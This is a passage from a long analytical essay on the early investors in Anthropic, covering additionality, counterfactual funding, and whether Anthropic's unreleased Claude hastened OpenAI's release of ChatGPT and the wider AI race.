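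It is less certain whether the board would use them against management. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that other charities doubt the foundation's independence. Filings on ProPublica show that in 2024 organisations related to the non-profit paid each of its eight outside directors between about $53,000 and $144,000. Karnofsky, Toner and McCauley had received nothing. Companies normally pay their directors, but a paid director has more to lose by falling out with the chief executive. Altman had rejoined the board by then, and of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo remained.

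## Anthropic's first two funding rounds, 2021 and 2022

The seven people who founded Anthropic in 2021 had done much of the work that put OpenAI ahead in language models. Dario Amodei had co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, and most of the founders had worked on a January 2020 paper about scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve as developers add data, computing power and parameters. At OpenAI, Amodei had argued for training the largest possible model as fast as possible and delaying its release, so that the company could use its lead to make the model safer. The founders did not leave because they thought OpenAI's models were too big, but Amodei's plan required leaders who were willing to wait, and the quarrel over the Microsoft deal had given him reason to doubt that Altman would be.

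A company that may hold back a finished product also needs patient shareholders. Anthropic registered as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profits. Its 2021 certificate of incorporation, the founding document it filed with the state of Delaware, gave that purpose as developing AI responsibly for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (Willison, 2026). Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit instead. The law allows directors to put such a purpose first but does not require it, and shareholders normally elect the directors, so the identity of the first shareholders mattered a great deal. Anthropic did not create a special class of shares for an independent trust until its Series C closed in 2023, according to its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

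Tallinn believes the founders did not want venture capitalists' desire for profit to strongly influence their early strategy. They found other investors easily. Tallinn contacted Dario Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI, according to Semafor. Moskovitz invested on the advice of Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband.

### What the Series A investors paid

Published accounts give the same total for the Series A, about $124 million, but different valuations of the company. NDTV Profit gives about $461 million, citing the data firm PitchBook. Forge's *Anthropic stock*, which takes its figures from certificates of incorporation, gives $623 million, with shares at $2.57 each. Investors would have bought 27% of the company at the lower valuation and 20% at the higher one. Subtracting the new money from the higher valuation leaves about $498 million, so the lower figure is not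 simply the company's value before the investment.

The higher figure is better supported. Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) also gives $623 million. World Journal's *Anthropic早期投資人賺翻 FTX創辦人卻痛失70倍報酬*, relaying a Financial Times report, says a $1.4 trillion listing would value Anthropic at about 2,300 times its worth in 2021, when the investor Anjney Midha first bought in. That implies a starting value of about $610 million.

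Anthropic's listing documents provide another check on Forge's records, though for later share prices. Amazon and Google invested largely through convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares at a set price. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) cites the amended prospectus for those prices, which were about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year. Forge lists shares issued at $20.93 and $50.48, ten times as much. Anthropic evidently split each share into ten before the listing, and the two sets of records otherwise match.

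Tallinn's stake after the Series A is not public, but what he paid can be roughly worked out from Forbes's later estimates. In the shares that Anthropic listed, the Series A price was 26 cents and the Series B price $1.12. At the $83 offer price, Series A shares had grown about 323-fold and Series B shares 74-fold. If Tallinn's $60 million grew 260-fold overall, he put about $45 million into the Series A and $15 million into the Series B. He would then have supplied more than a third of the Series A and owned about 7% of the company. This calculation is only as reliable as Forbes's estimates, but it suggests that he was a much bigger shareholder in the young Anthropic than he had been in DeepMind.

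### Would venture capital have paid?

In 2025 Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, published an essay accusing Anthropic's founders of speeding up AI, first at OpenAI and then by starting a competitor. He also blamed people concerned about safety for helping them. He said he was arguing a case against the company rather than giving a balanced assessment. Tallinn replied on an online forum.

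Tallinn said critics wrongly imply that AI would have advanced much more slowly if he had not invested. In most of the alternative worlds he could imagine, venture firms would have funded Anthropic from the start, as they did several other companies founded by people from OpenAI. He was certain that the founders would have raised as much without him and Moskovitz, perhaps at a better valuation.

Ellen accepted that venture firms would probably have provided a few hundred million dollars anyway. The evidence from the time is more mixed than either man suggested. Midha's early investment shows some financiers were interested, but World Journal reports that two of the best-known venture firms, Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz, never invested in Anthropic. Thrive's founder, Josh Kushner, said his firm prefers to back only one company in a field, and it had chosen OpenAI. Forge does list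 Andreessen Horowitz among the Series C investors, but the same list includes FTX's venture arm, which was bankrupt by then, so Forge's investor lists are less reliable than its prices.

Cohere, a comparable company founded by former Google researchers to build language models, raised $40 million from venture investors in September 2021, four months after Anthropic's $124 million Series A. Anthropic's founders had a stronger record, having built GPT-3, and could probably have raised more than Cohere, but it is less clear that they could have raised three times as much. If venture firms would have supplied $100 million of the $124 million, the safety-motivated investors as a group had an additionality of about 0.2. Tallinn's additionality would have been lower, because the others might have covered part of his share.

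The suggestion that Anthropic could have got a better valuation is also awkward for Tallinn. If a venture firm would have valued the company at $800 million, the founders could have raised $124 million by selling 15.5% of it instead of 20%. They would in effect have given up an extra 4.5% of the company to have Tallinn and Moskovitz as shareholders. In Oehmke and Opp's model, a responsible investor changes a company by accepting a worse return, but here the founders would have accepted worse terms to protect a plan they already had, and the investors would have got a bargain.

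Tallinn had two other reasons to invest. According to CzechCrunch, he told Äripäev that he tries to invest in AI companies simply so that he can be there and talk to people. He also invested to have more money for safety work. The amount he donates depends on his wealth, and he expects his donations to be needed most if AI advances quickly, so AI shares are a kind of insurance. If AI stalls, the shares lose value, but safety work also needs less money.

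When another participant asked Tallinn whether he had been able to take any profits out of Anthropic, he acknowledged that the insurance works badly if dangerous AI arrives very soon, because he could not easily sell shares in a private company. Anthropic did not list until five and a half years after the Series A, and even then early shareholders had to wait several months to sell. The insurance therefore pays out if AI advances quickly, as long as there is still time to sell the shares and spend the money.

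### What the safety community could have withheld

Ellen's better argument is that Anthropic could have lost much of its support if respected figures in AI safety had opposed it. Instead, when the company started, they recommended that engineers apply for jobs there. He would have preferred the safety community to coordinate against helping another company that wanted to build AGI.

Tallinn thought it plausible that like-minded investors had helped Anthropic make its first hires, but was not sure. Some early staff did join for the mission. An employee who started in 2021 replied to Ellen that Anthropic had seemed an extraordinarily good way to help AI go well, and still did. The employee had written down in advance some reasons to quit, including a severe or wilful violation of the company's safety policy. Someone like that might have stayed away if the most trusted people in the field had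 advised against joining.

Ellen named several drawbacks of a boycott. It would have turned the founders against the safety community, which would have lost both the profits and its influence over their work. It might also have changed who worked at Anthropic. The founders had already left OpenAI and could have recruited from Google or the universities, so the company might have grown more slowly but with fewer people who cared about safety. Whether that would have been better depends on how much its early staff made AI safer compared with how much they sped up its development.

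Ellen also proposed, more modestly, that if Tallinn has doubts about a company but expects venture firms to fund it anyway, he could publish his doubts before investing. Engineers could then judge whether to apply, and outsiders could hold the executives to account. This would have had little downside for Tallinn, although a founder might prefer an investor who kept quiet. He instead told Semafor about his worry over proliferation in 2023, two years after leading the round.

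### Why Wei Dai declined

Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose 1998 proposal for digital money anticipated Bitcoin, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of the company's plans and views on safety, or to take part personally in something he thought made a catastrophe more likely. He also worried that owning shares would bias his thoughts and statements in Anthropic's favour.

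None of these reasons depends on additionality. Even if another investor would have bought the same shares, Dai's name would still have been on the list and his judgement still at risk. The third reason seems particularly strong for someone whose main contribution to AI safety is his writing. A person who stands to make billions from a company has a motive to find it safer than it is, and may not notice that this affects his judgement.

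Someone later asked Dai whether he regretted missing a return of about 350 times his money, given the good he could have done with it. He said he did not. He had often regretted directing resources to other people's projects, because well-meaning people often make things worse, and he struggled to find anything he was confident would do more good than harm. Profits are a good reason to invest only if the investor can find something useful to spend them on. Tallinn was more confident that he could find useful projects, although he agreed that not knowing whether a project helps or harms is a constant problem in his own grant-making.

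The signalling problem had made Tallinn hesitate too, and he discussed it at the time with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Looking back, he did not think the world would obviously have been better if he had declined, though he acknowledged that the difference might not be visible yet.

### Judging a policy instead of an act

Tallinn conceded that the criticism of his investments was fair from the perspective of functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares developed. Under ordinary decision theory, people should compare the effects that each possible act would cause, whereas under FDT they should choose as though they were deciding for everyone whose reasoning is relevantly the same as theirs. Tallinn said he uses the term loosely, to mean judging a policy by what happens when everyone in a similar position follows it. He noted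 that his policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety resembled those of Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, a charity that Tallinn co-founded.

A policy of investing, shared by safety-minded investors, can make a large difference to how much a company raises even when no single investment does. Suppose five such investors each put $25 million into a hypothetical $125 million round, and ordinary investors would supply at most $75 million if there were room. If one of the five drops out, ordinary investors replace the money and the company still raises the full amount. If all five drop out, the round is $50 million short.

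The policy should get more weight the more closely the other investors' decisions follow one's own. Suppose the other four would normally invest, but if one investor's reasoning led to a refusal, each of the others would independently have a 90% chance of doing the same. The round would then fall short 95% of the time, and the average shortfall, counting fully funded rounds as zero, would be $40 million. If the chance were only 10%, the round would fall short less than 1% of the time, and the average shortfall would be about $95,000.

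Dai thinks the real figure for human beings is very low. His view carries some weight because he originated updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT. He said that the research is not advanced enough for anyone to apply such theories with confidence, and that if someone did the math, the group of people whose choices are really correlated with one's own would probably be tiny. It might contain little more than copies of oneself in other possible universes. People differ in their ethics, their attitudes to risk and to giving away money, and their views of AI safety and other people's intentions. If the group is that small, FDT leads to much the same choices as ordinary decision theory, which Dai relies on along with common-sense morality.

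Another participant replied that the theory should give some weight to people who reason somewhat alike. A third objected that refusing to invest on FDT grounds could only influence other people who believe in FDT, since everyone else would keep investing. The history of the Series A supports Dai's view, because he and Tallinn made opposite choices about the same company even though they moved in the same circles and shared many of the same worries.

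Investors do not need an unusual decision theory to act together, however. Tallinn knew Moskovitz's advisers and could have called them to propose that they all refuse to invest, or all insist on the same conditions. He would then have been influencing the others in the ordinary way, so Dai's objection does not apply to Ellen's proposal to coordinate. The proposal's weakness is that ordinary investors might still have supplied the missing money. In 2021 they probably could have supplied most of it, but that may not be true of the Series B.

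### Bankman-Fried's $500 million

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was one of the most prominent effective altruists. He led Anthropic's $580 million Series B, announced in spring 2022, and supplied $500 million of it through his companies. Head Topics' *Sam Bankman-Fried Missed $35 Billion Anthropic Windfall After FTX Sold Stake* dates his investment to late 2021 and says it bought 13.5% of Anthropic. The shares had no voting rights. Tallinn has stressed that Anthropic was already well on its way when this money came. Its share price had risen more than fourfold since the Series A, but it had no product.

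Anthropic released its first Claude model to the public in March 2023. Bankman-Fried had supplied 71% of the $704 million that the company announced in its first two rounds. Google also invested before the release. All the shares that Forge lists under the Series A and Series B add up to $1.1 billion raised by February 2023, and Bankman-Fried supplied 45% of that total.

Computing power was the main thing such a company had to buy, and without this money, Anthropic would have had far less of it early on. Anthropic did not say in its announcement how much it would spend on chips. If it had spent half of Bankman-Fried's money renting, at $2 an hour each, A100s, which were then Nvidia's best chips for training AI, it could have kept roughly 14,000 of them running for a year. That would have been enough to train a model like GPT-3 about 180 times. Half of the Series A would have rented only about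 3,500 chips for a year.

| Date | Main buyers | Sum | Price per share before the split | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 (Series A) | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | $125 million | $2.57 | $623 million |
| 2022 to February 2023 (Series B) | Bankman-Fried, then Google and others | $982 million | $11.23 | $4.0 billion |
| May 2023 (Series C) | Spark Capital, Google, Salesforce and others | $446 million | $11.23 | $4.6 billion |
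| October 2023 (Series D) | Google | $1.05 billion | $30.00 | $14.6 billion |

Share prices from Forge are the best evidence on whether anyone else would have paid. Google and the Series C investors paid $11.23 a share, the same price Bankman-Fried had paid a year or more earlier, even though Anthropic by then had working models and ChatGPT had shown how popular a chatbot could be. If other investors had been eager to buy at that price in early 2022, it should have risen by 2023, so Bankman-Fried probably paid more than the market would have. The comparison is imperfect because technology shares fell during 2022, and FTX's bankruptcy left a large block of Anthropic's shares waiting for a buyer, which may have put off other investors.

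Similar companies raised much less at the time. Cohere raised $125 million in February 2022. That spring Inflection, which DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman started with Reid Hoffman, raised $225 million. If venture firms had put the same amounts into Anthropic in place of Bankman-Fried's $500 million, his additionality would have been between 0.55 and 0.75. It would be lower if he committed the money in late 2021, when investors were more generous, or if Google would have invested sooner to fill the gap. Even so, his additionality is much higher than any plausible figure for Tallinn.

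Without Bankman-Fried, Anthropic would probably have survived on a smaller budget until richer investors took an interest. Google became an investor about ten months after Anthropic announced the round, so his money may have given Anthropic about an extra year. His $500 million mattered more than its share of Anthropic's total funding suggests. By mid-2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion, according to Zvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and Bankman-Fried's contribution was about a third of 1% of that. But the company still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, and his contribution was equivalent to about 5% of the $9.4 billion it had used up.

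### Google, Amazon and money that comes back

Google's first investment in Anthropic was $300 million. Forge records $982 million of Series B shares, $402 million more than Anthropic had announced, and lists Google's venture arm among the buyers, so most of the difference probably came from Google. Google, which backers of DeepMind and OpenAI had once feared, was now helping to fund a competitor to its own laboratories.

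Anthropic raised much larger sums after these two rounds. OODA Loop's *Inside the Funding Frenzy at Anthropic, One of A.I.’s Hottest Start-Ups* (2024) summarises a New York Times account of how the company raised $7.3 billion in a year, beginning with its $450 million Series C in May 2023. Two Asian telecoms companies had added $100 million by August. Amazon then committed $4 billion, Google $2 billion and the venture firm Menlo Ventures $750 million. By the end of the year-long fundraising, Anthropic's revenue was only about $8 million a month.

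The totals overstate how much new money reached Anthropic, because in one of the deals it agreed to buy chips and cloud computing from its investors, so some of the cash went back to them. That made the investment cheaper for Amazon and Google than it looked, and gave them a reason to invest that Tallinn and Bankman-Fried did not have. By the time of the listing, the two companies were set to own 28.4% of Anthropic, all in non-voting shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*.

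Effective altruists argued about what Amazon would otherwise have done with its $4 billion. One thought the money would have gone to an AI company with no interest in alignment, so Anthropic was in effect taxing commercial investment in AI, at a rate he guessed was about 50%, and spending the tax on safety. Another replied that without Anthropic, no other company would have been close enough to OpenAI to be worth so much, because Anthropic's founders were the people who had made OpenAI's language models work. On this view, Amazon's money would not have gone to a frontier developer at all.

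The second argument is more convincing for 2023. OpenAI was tied to Microsoft, and Google had its own laboratories, so a cloud company that wanted a leading AI partner had few options. Amazon could have backed Inflection or Cohere, but it would have bought a weaker position and might have paid less. If so, the early investors helped create a company that large technology companies could invest in. Tallinn's plan to displace careless investors does not account for this effect, because Amazon's billions added to the money he had displaced. This applies more strongly to Bankman-Fried, who supplied nearly half of the money that Anthropic raised before it released Claude.

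### Who gained from the FTX stake

FTX collapsed in November 2022, after a rush of withdrawals revealed that $8 billion of customers' money was missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. He had spent the missing money on property, political donations and investments, including Anthropic. Some of the money from Anthropic's largest funder therefore came from FTX customers who did not know it was being invested there.

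The people managing FTX's bankruptcy sold the Anthropic shares in 2024 for $1.34 billion, an $840 million profit, and used the money to repay creditors. The original $500 million had bought about 44.5 million shares at $11.23 each, so the sale brought in about $30 a share, the same price Google had paid the previous October. Bankman-Fried has complained about the sale from prison, since the stake would have been worth about $35 billion at the listing, but the managers had a duty to repay creditors and no reason to risk the money on AI for two more years.

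The buyers of Bankman-Fried's stake profited most from it. The largest was Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment fund, and the trading firm Jane Street also bought shares. None of the buyers had promised to spend the profits on AI safety. An investor who plans to donate the gains has to keep the shares long enough to make them, and Bankman-Fried's fraud prevented him from doing so. If he had been honest and solvent, his stake might have become one of the largest sources of safety funding in the world, though without the fraud he might also have had much less than $500 million to invest.

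The shares' lack of voting rights turned out to be lucky for Anthropic. If the shares had carried votes, the bankruptcy managers would have sold 13.5% of the votes in a leading AI company, less some dilution, to the highest bidder. The founders had taken most of their early money from someone who shared many of their beliefs, but they gave him no formal power, so whoever held the shares after him got none.

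### Influence in the two rounds

Series A investors had more formal influence than Bankman-Fried, although they supplied less money and were easier to replace. Luke Muehlhauser, whom Tallinn had recommended as a director, served on Anthropic's board until 2024. The Series A shares were also counted separately in one way of overriding the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of the version its author obtained from Delaware, describes the shareholder votes needed to change the Trust's arrangements. By late 2025, shareholders could override the Trust with either 85% of all voting shares or a combination of 75% of the founders' shares, half of the Series A shares and 75% of the other voting shares held by investors.

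If Tallinn still held more than a third of the Series A shares, he could have blocked the second route with only a few allies from the same round, such as Moskovitz, by keeping the other Series A investors from reaching half. Few investors who own about 1% of a company have this much power. But it could prevent only one kind of change, and the 85% route did not require the Series A investors' separate consent. It also gave the Series A investors no say over how fast Anthropic trained its models or when it released them.

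Tallinn had to rely on persuasion on those questions. The clearest public test of his influence came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Anthropic did not sign, which disappointed Tallinn. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, told Semafor that it has a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn may have had more success in private, but he has not named a decision that Anthropic made differently because of him.

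The founders have since secured the control they wanted when they chose their first investors. According to Zvi, a single share that they control jointly carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters after the listing, however many shares the company sells to the public. Tallinn can therefore still contact Amodei but cannot outvote the founders on those matters.

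## The release of ChatGPT and the part Anthropic played in it

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that it described as a research preview. It attracted a million users in five days, and other companies rushed to build and sell similar products. Anthropic already had a chatbot, Claude, but had chosen not to release it. Karen Hao, a journalist who has written a book about OpenAI, reports that rumours of Anthropic's chatbot prompted OpenAI to release its own. If she is right, Anthropic, which Tallinn and others had funded to make AI safer, helped to start the race.

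### Why OpenAI went ahead in November

techyes (2024) traces ChatGPT back to WebGPT, a December 2021 project that could search the internet and write answers. Its developers liked the conversational format and added something similar to GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3. Anthropic finished training Claude in the summer of 2022, too late to have given OpenAI the idea of building a chatbot, though it could have affected when OpenAI released one.

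Published accounts give different reasons for the timing. According to a February 2023 Forbes article quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI's leaders shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to concentrate on tools for particular fields. They changed their minds in November, after those tools failed to catch on inside the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion created a surge of interest in AI. Brockman told Forbes that nobody at OpenAI had been very impressed by ChatGPT.

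The New York Times reported the same month that OpenAI executives feared a rival would upstage them with a chatbot before they could release GPT-4, a much stronger model due in early 2023. In Hao's account, that rival was Anthropic. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, which summarises a 2025 article in The Atlantic, also says that Altman hoped to beat a competitor to market and released ChatGPT although some employees thought it was unfinished.

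These accounts are compatible. The failure of the other tools explains why OpenAI returned to the chatbot, and fear of a rival explains why it hurried. But either alone would have been a reason to release ChatGPT. OpenAI also had other competitors to worry about, since Character.AI had opened its chatbots to the public that September. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch*, Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, recalled that executives spent an entire meeting on whether to release ChatGPT and were unsure that it was "worth our time", so the decision was not simply a panic.

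In a forum discussion of Anthropic's strategy in 2023, one participant gave a 30% chance that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. The WebGPT project makes that unlikely. The weaker claim, that OpenAI would have waited longer to release ChatGPT if Anthropic had not existed, seems about as likely as not. In any case, OpenAI would probably have offered a chatbot by the time it released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT.

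### Claude stays private

Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic* that the company's roughly 50 employees were in awe of the first Claude in the summer of 2022. Amodei knew that releasing it could bring Anthropic fame and fortune, but he decided to keep testing it internally because he did not want to trigger a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later. In 2024, Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected he had done the right thing, but said it was "not totally clear-cut".

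The delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, in Perrigo's estimate. Amodei called it "very commercially expensive" in a 2026 podcast interview, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), and NDTV reports that the company lost its lead in the market because of it. But Amodei could not have known in advance how much the delay would cost. Some of OpenAI's staff bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an Atlantic article quoted in Willison (2023). If Anthropic's leaders had similar expectations, they thought they were giving up far less than they did. The delay is therefore weaker evidence of their willingness to sacrifice profits than its eventual cost suggests.

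Perrigo found that many people in AI safety trusted Amodei's warnings more than Altman's because Anthropic had held Claude back. In October 2023 Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, co-wrote a paper praising Anthropic for avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". Altman told her the paper could cause problems for OpenAI, which was under government investigation, and later told other executives that he had reprimanded her, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*.

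Toner's paper was about costly signals. *Decoding Intentions*, a summary by the paper's publisher, CSET at Georgetown University, explains these as promises or commitments that would bring political, reputational or financial damage to anyone who broke them. Anthropic had made no public promise about Claude and could have released it at any time. Its delay was costly because the company gave up customers and publicity, but the delay became useful as a signal only when outsiders learned of it.

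This may be why the delay did not prevent a race. In the economic models where one company's restraint slows its rivals, they must know about it and believe it will last. If Hao's account is correct, OpenAI had heard about Anthropic's chatbot but not about the decision to hold it back, so it hurried to beat a launch that Anthropic was not planning. Another participant in the 2023 discussion argued that the best way to avoid speeding up AI is not to build a powerful model, and the next best is to build one in complete secrecy. Letting competitors find out is worse, in this view, but still better than a public demonstration or release.

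A public commitment might not have worked either. Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that rivals would be delighted if the company announced it was slowing down, because they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring people who wanted to be at the frontier. His argument may apply less to 2022, when OpenAI's leaders were unsure whether a chatbot was worth releasing.

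Whether Anthropic delayed or hastened the race depends on what it would otherwise have done. The race might have started about three months earlier if Anthropic had released Claude in the summer of 2022, or later if it had never built Claude. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, the same month as GPT-4, and explained that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

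### Google and Microsoft respond

Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's launch and moved staff onto competing products. On 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after the launch, the company announced its chatbot Bard. Google had held back its earlier chatbots because they made factual errors, and Bard made them too, giving a wrong answer about a space telescope in Google's own advertisement.

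Microsoft announced another multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January and added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, the day after Google announced Bard. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance. The Bing chatbot insulted or threatened some early users. Both companies had released products with obvious faults to keep up, which was the kind of race Amodei had hoped to avoid.

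*AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'* (Crouse, 2025) describes a 2025 interview in which Hassabis said he would have preferred a slower path, keeping AI in the laboratory longer and using it for problems such as curing cancer. He also said that none of the laboratories with systems like ChatGPT, including OpenAI, had fully understood how useful people would find them.

He went further in Huge Conversations' *The hardest problem AI ever solved with Google DeepMind CEO* (2026). In his ideal world, the best scientists would have worked together on AGI, as physicists do at CERN, and made sure they understood each step before taking the next. That might have taken a decade or two longer. Meanwhile, they could have built narrow systems like DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Instead, companies are in what he called a "ferocious commercial pressure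 race".

Hassabis was comparing the present with a world in which the leading developers cooperated, and they had shown little sign of doing so before November 2022, so those extra decades are not an estimate of ChatGPT's effect. He also saw benefits in what happened. The public can use systems only three to six months behind those in the laboratories and so has time to get used to them, and millions of users find faults that a company's own tests miss. But at an event in June 2026 he warned of a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

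### An earlier product is not earlier AI

In 2023 a critic on an online forum told Karnofsky that Anthropic had shortened, or would shorten, AI timelines by 3 to 5 months. Karnofsky had argued that a successful and careful AI company could reduce the risks, and that one more competitor would add little pressure in a field that already had many. The critic answered that almost nobody else had released models as good as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Without Anthropic, the critic argued, OpenAI could have relied on ChatGPT for longer instead of having to match features such as a version of Claude that could read about 75,000 words at once. Most of the 3 to 5 months came from the critic's guess that OpenAI had released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier because of Anthropic.

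The critic was right that the number of close competitors matters more than the number of companies in the field. But Karnofsky objected to the assumption that releasing a product some months early brings transformative AI forward by the same amount. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back until GPT-4 was ready, its researchers would have kept working in the meantime, and so would researchers at other established companies, which already had enough money to work at nearly full speed. The early release could speed up research only through the extra people and money it attracted. For example, if newcomers did a tenth of the field's useful work and started three months sooner, the field would gain just over a week.

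The newcomers might not even have started much sooner. Karnofsky described two ways investors might decide how much to spend. In one, a breakthrough product creates as much excitement as the field can absorb, and money and talent then take time to arrive, so an earlier ChatGPT would make both arrive sooner. In the other, investors respond to what the best AI can do, so they would have spent about as much once they saw GPT-4, whether or not ChatGPT had come first. He thought the truth was somewhere in between.

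The critic thought the effects would compound, because early investment pays for more chips and researchers, and better AI then helps build the next generation. On this view, a release three months early would bring transformative AI forward by more than three months. Karnofsky replied that most of these things would have happened anyway. If every step comes three months sooner, the last step also comes three months sooner. For the effect to be larger, the early release would have to cause something that would not otherwise have happened, such as a lasting rivalry between Google and Microsoft.

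Karnofsky also pointed out that a later ChatGPT would have delayed politicians' attention to AI. Research was already going on before ChatGPT, but many governments took little interest until the public did. A release that brought AI forward by two weeks and regulation by three months might therefore have left the world better prepared.

He had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, so he was not a neutral judge. But in mid-2022 he had been considerably more negative about the idea of a careful AI company because he feared this kind of acceleration. After ChatGPT came out, he thought another competitor could do much less additional harm, although he was still ambivalent. His change of mind is a weak defense of the people who funded Anthropic in 2021, before most of the harm he had feared could have happened.

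### From $10 billion to a few weeks

Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, tried to estimate how much the whole ChatGPT release affected AI development. Their argument began in the comments on Christiano's essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a method in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers that people would rate highly. Christiano had worked on RLHF at OpenAI to make AI safer, and Habryka thought it was the main reason for ChatGPT's success.

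Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. When Christiano called this unreasonable, Habryka set out his assumptions:

1. Total investment in AI in 2023 would be between $200 billion and $500 billion, including what large companies spent internally.
2. Investment could vary by about 50% from one year to another.
3. About half of that variation, or $50–125 billion, depended on which products succeeded.
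4. ChatGPT, as by far the most successful product, could account for 8% to 20% of that amount, or $10 billion.

Another participant thought the total was inflated. If four technology companies each invested $50 billion, and each new employee cost $300,000 in salary and twice that in equipment, each company would have to hire about 55,000 people, which seemed implausible in 2023. But Christiano accepted the $10 billion figure once he saw how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment, because under that definition it was an increase of only 2% to 5%.

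He thought such an increase could bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He did not give a full calculation, but a simple one produces similar figures. If investment doubles every year, an extra 2% to 5% raises it to the level it would otherwise have reached 1.5 to 3.7 weeks later. The effect on research is smaller because the extra money cannot immediately produce more skilled researchers, and each additional dollar achieves less than the one before. The same increase would matter more if investment grew more slowly. At 30% a year, it would be worth 4 to 10 weeks before these reductions.

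Christiano estimated overall that AGI would have come 1 to 4 weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money that ChatGPT attracted was three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards AGI. That would raise an estimate of 1 to 2 weeks to 3 to 10 weeks. He also saw a small chance that the release had greatly intensified the race between companies. He was especially worried about Google and Microsoft, which he considered less careful than the existing AGI laboratories and powerful enough to obstruct regulation.

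### Fundamentals or accidents

The two men disagreed more deeply about how technology develops. Christiano said he tended to think that fundamentals mattered more, while Habryka thought events were more contingent and random. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded because people had not realised how good language models already were, and that somebody was going to show them, probably with GPT-4 a few months later. He also thought that if Habryka's way of giving credit were applied to every cause, the total would far exceed the effect being explained. The invention of the transformer, Google's caution, GPT-3 and Microsoft's willingness to invest had all affected how much money went into AI, and they could not each account for most of it.

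Christiano later qualified this point in Habryka's favour. Independent influences partly cancel out, so a hundred of them, each able to raise or lower investment by $10 billion, would typically change the total by about $100 billion rather than $1 trillion. Many influences could therefore have been as large as the one Habryka had claimed for ChatGPT. Habryka also argued that a few products have far more influence than the rest, so people tend to underestimate the most successful one. After a report that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

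They also disagreed about whether RLHF had been essential. Christiano thought OpenAI could have made a similar chatbot by training it on examples of good dialogue, and that better underlying models and a free, convenient website mattered more. Habryka saw the Bing chatbot's bad behaviour as evidence against this, because Microsoft appeared to have trained it without RLHF. Another participant blamed poor training, noting that some earlier models without RLHF had not shown the same faults. Christiano thought the larger potential harm came from safety-minded people helping to train language models at all, which is closer to the complaint about Anthropic.

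The history of the release partly supports both men. OpenAI had shelved the chatbot weeks before, and its staff did not foresee how popular it would be, so the release date was largely accidental. But at least four companies had capable chatbots in 2022, and GPT-4 was on its way. Fortune compared ChatGPT to the iPod and the iPhone, which made existing kinds of device popular. Without ChatGPT, another product would probably have made chatbots popular by the end of 2023.

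The release may still have done harm. When a commenter argued that research has no effect if others would have done it anyway, Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters a lot and is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. He and Habryka disagreed about the size of the speedup.

### How much of this belongs to the funders

Anthropic's safety-motivated funders are responsible for only part of these weeks. Their share can be roughly estimated by multiplying the chance that Anthropic depended on their money, the chance that its existence triggered the release of ChatGPT, and the effect of the release. Suppose the first chance is 5%, since other investors would probably have funded Anthropic, and the second is 50%. The result is about 4 hours with Christiano's lowest figure of 1 week, and about 3 days with Habryka's highest of 16 weeks.

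| Chance that Anthropic depended on the money | Chance that it triggered the release | Effect of the release | Average effect of the funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 1 week | 4 hours |
| 5% | 50% | 4 weeks | 17 hours |
| 5% | 50% | 16 weeks | 2.8 days |
| 50% | 50% | 4 weeks | 1 week |
| 50% | 50% | 40 weeks | 10 weeks |

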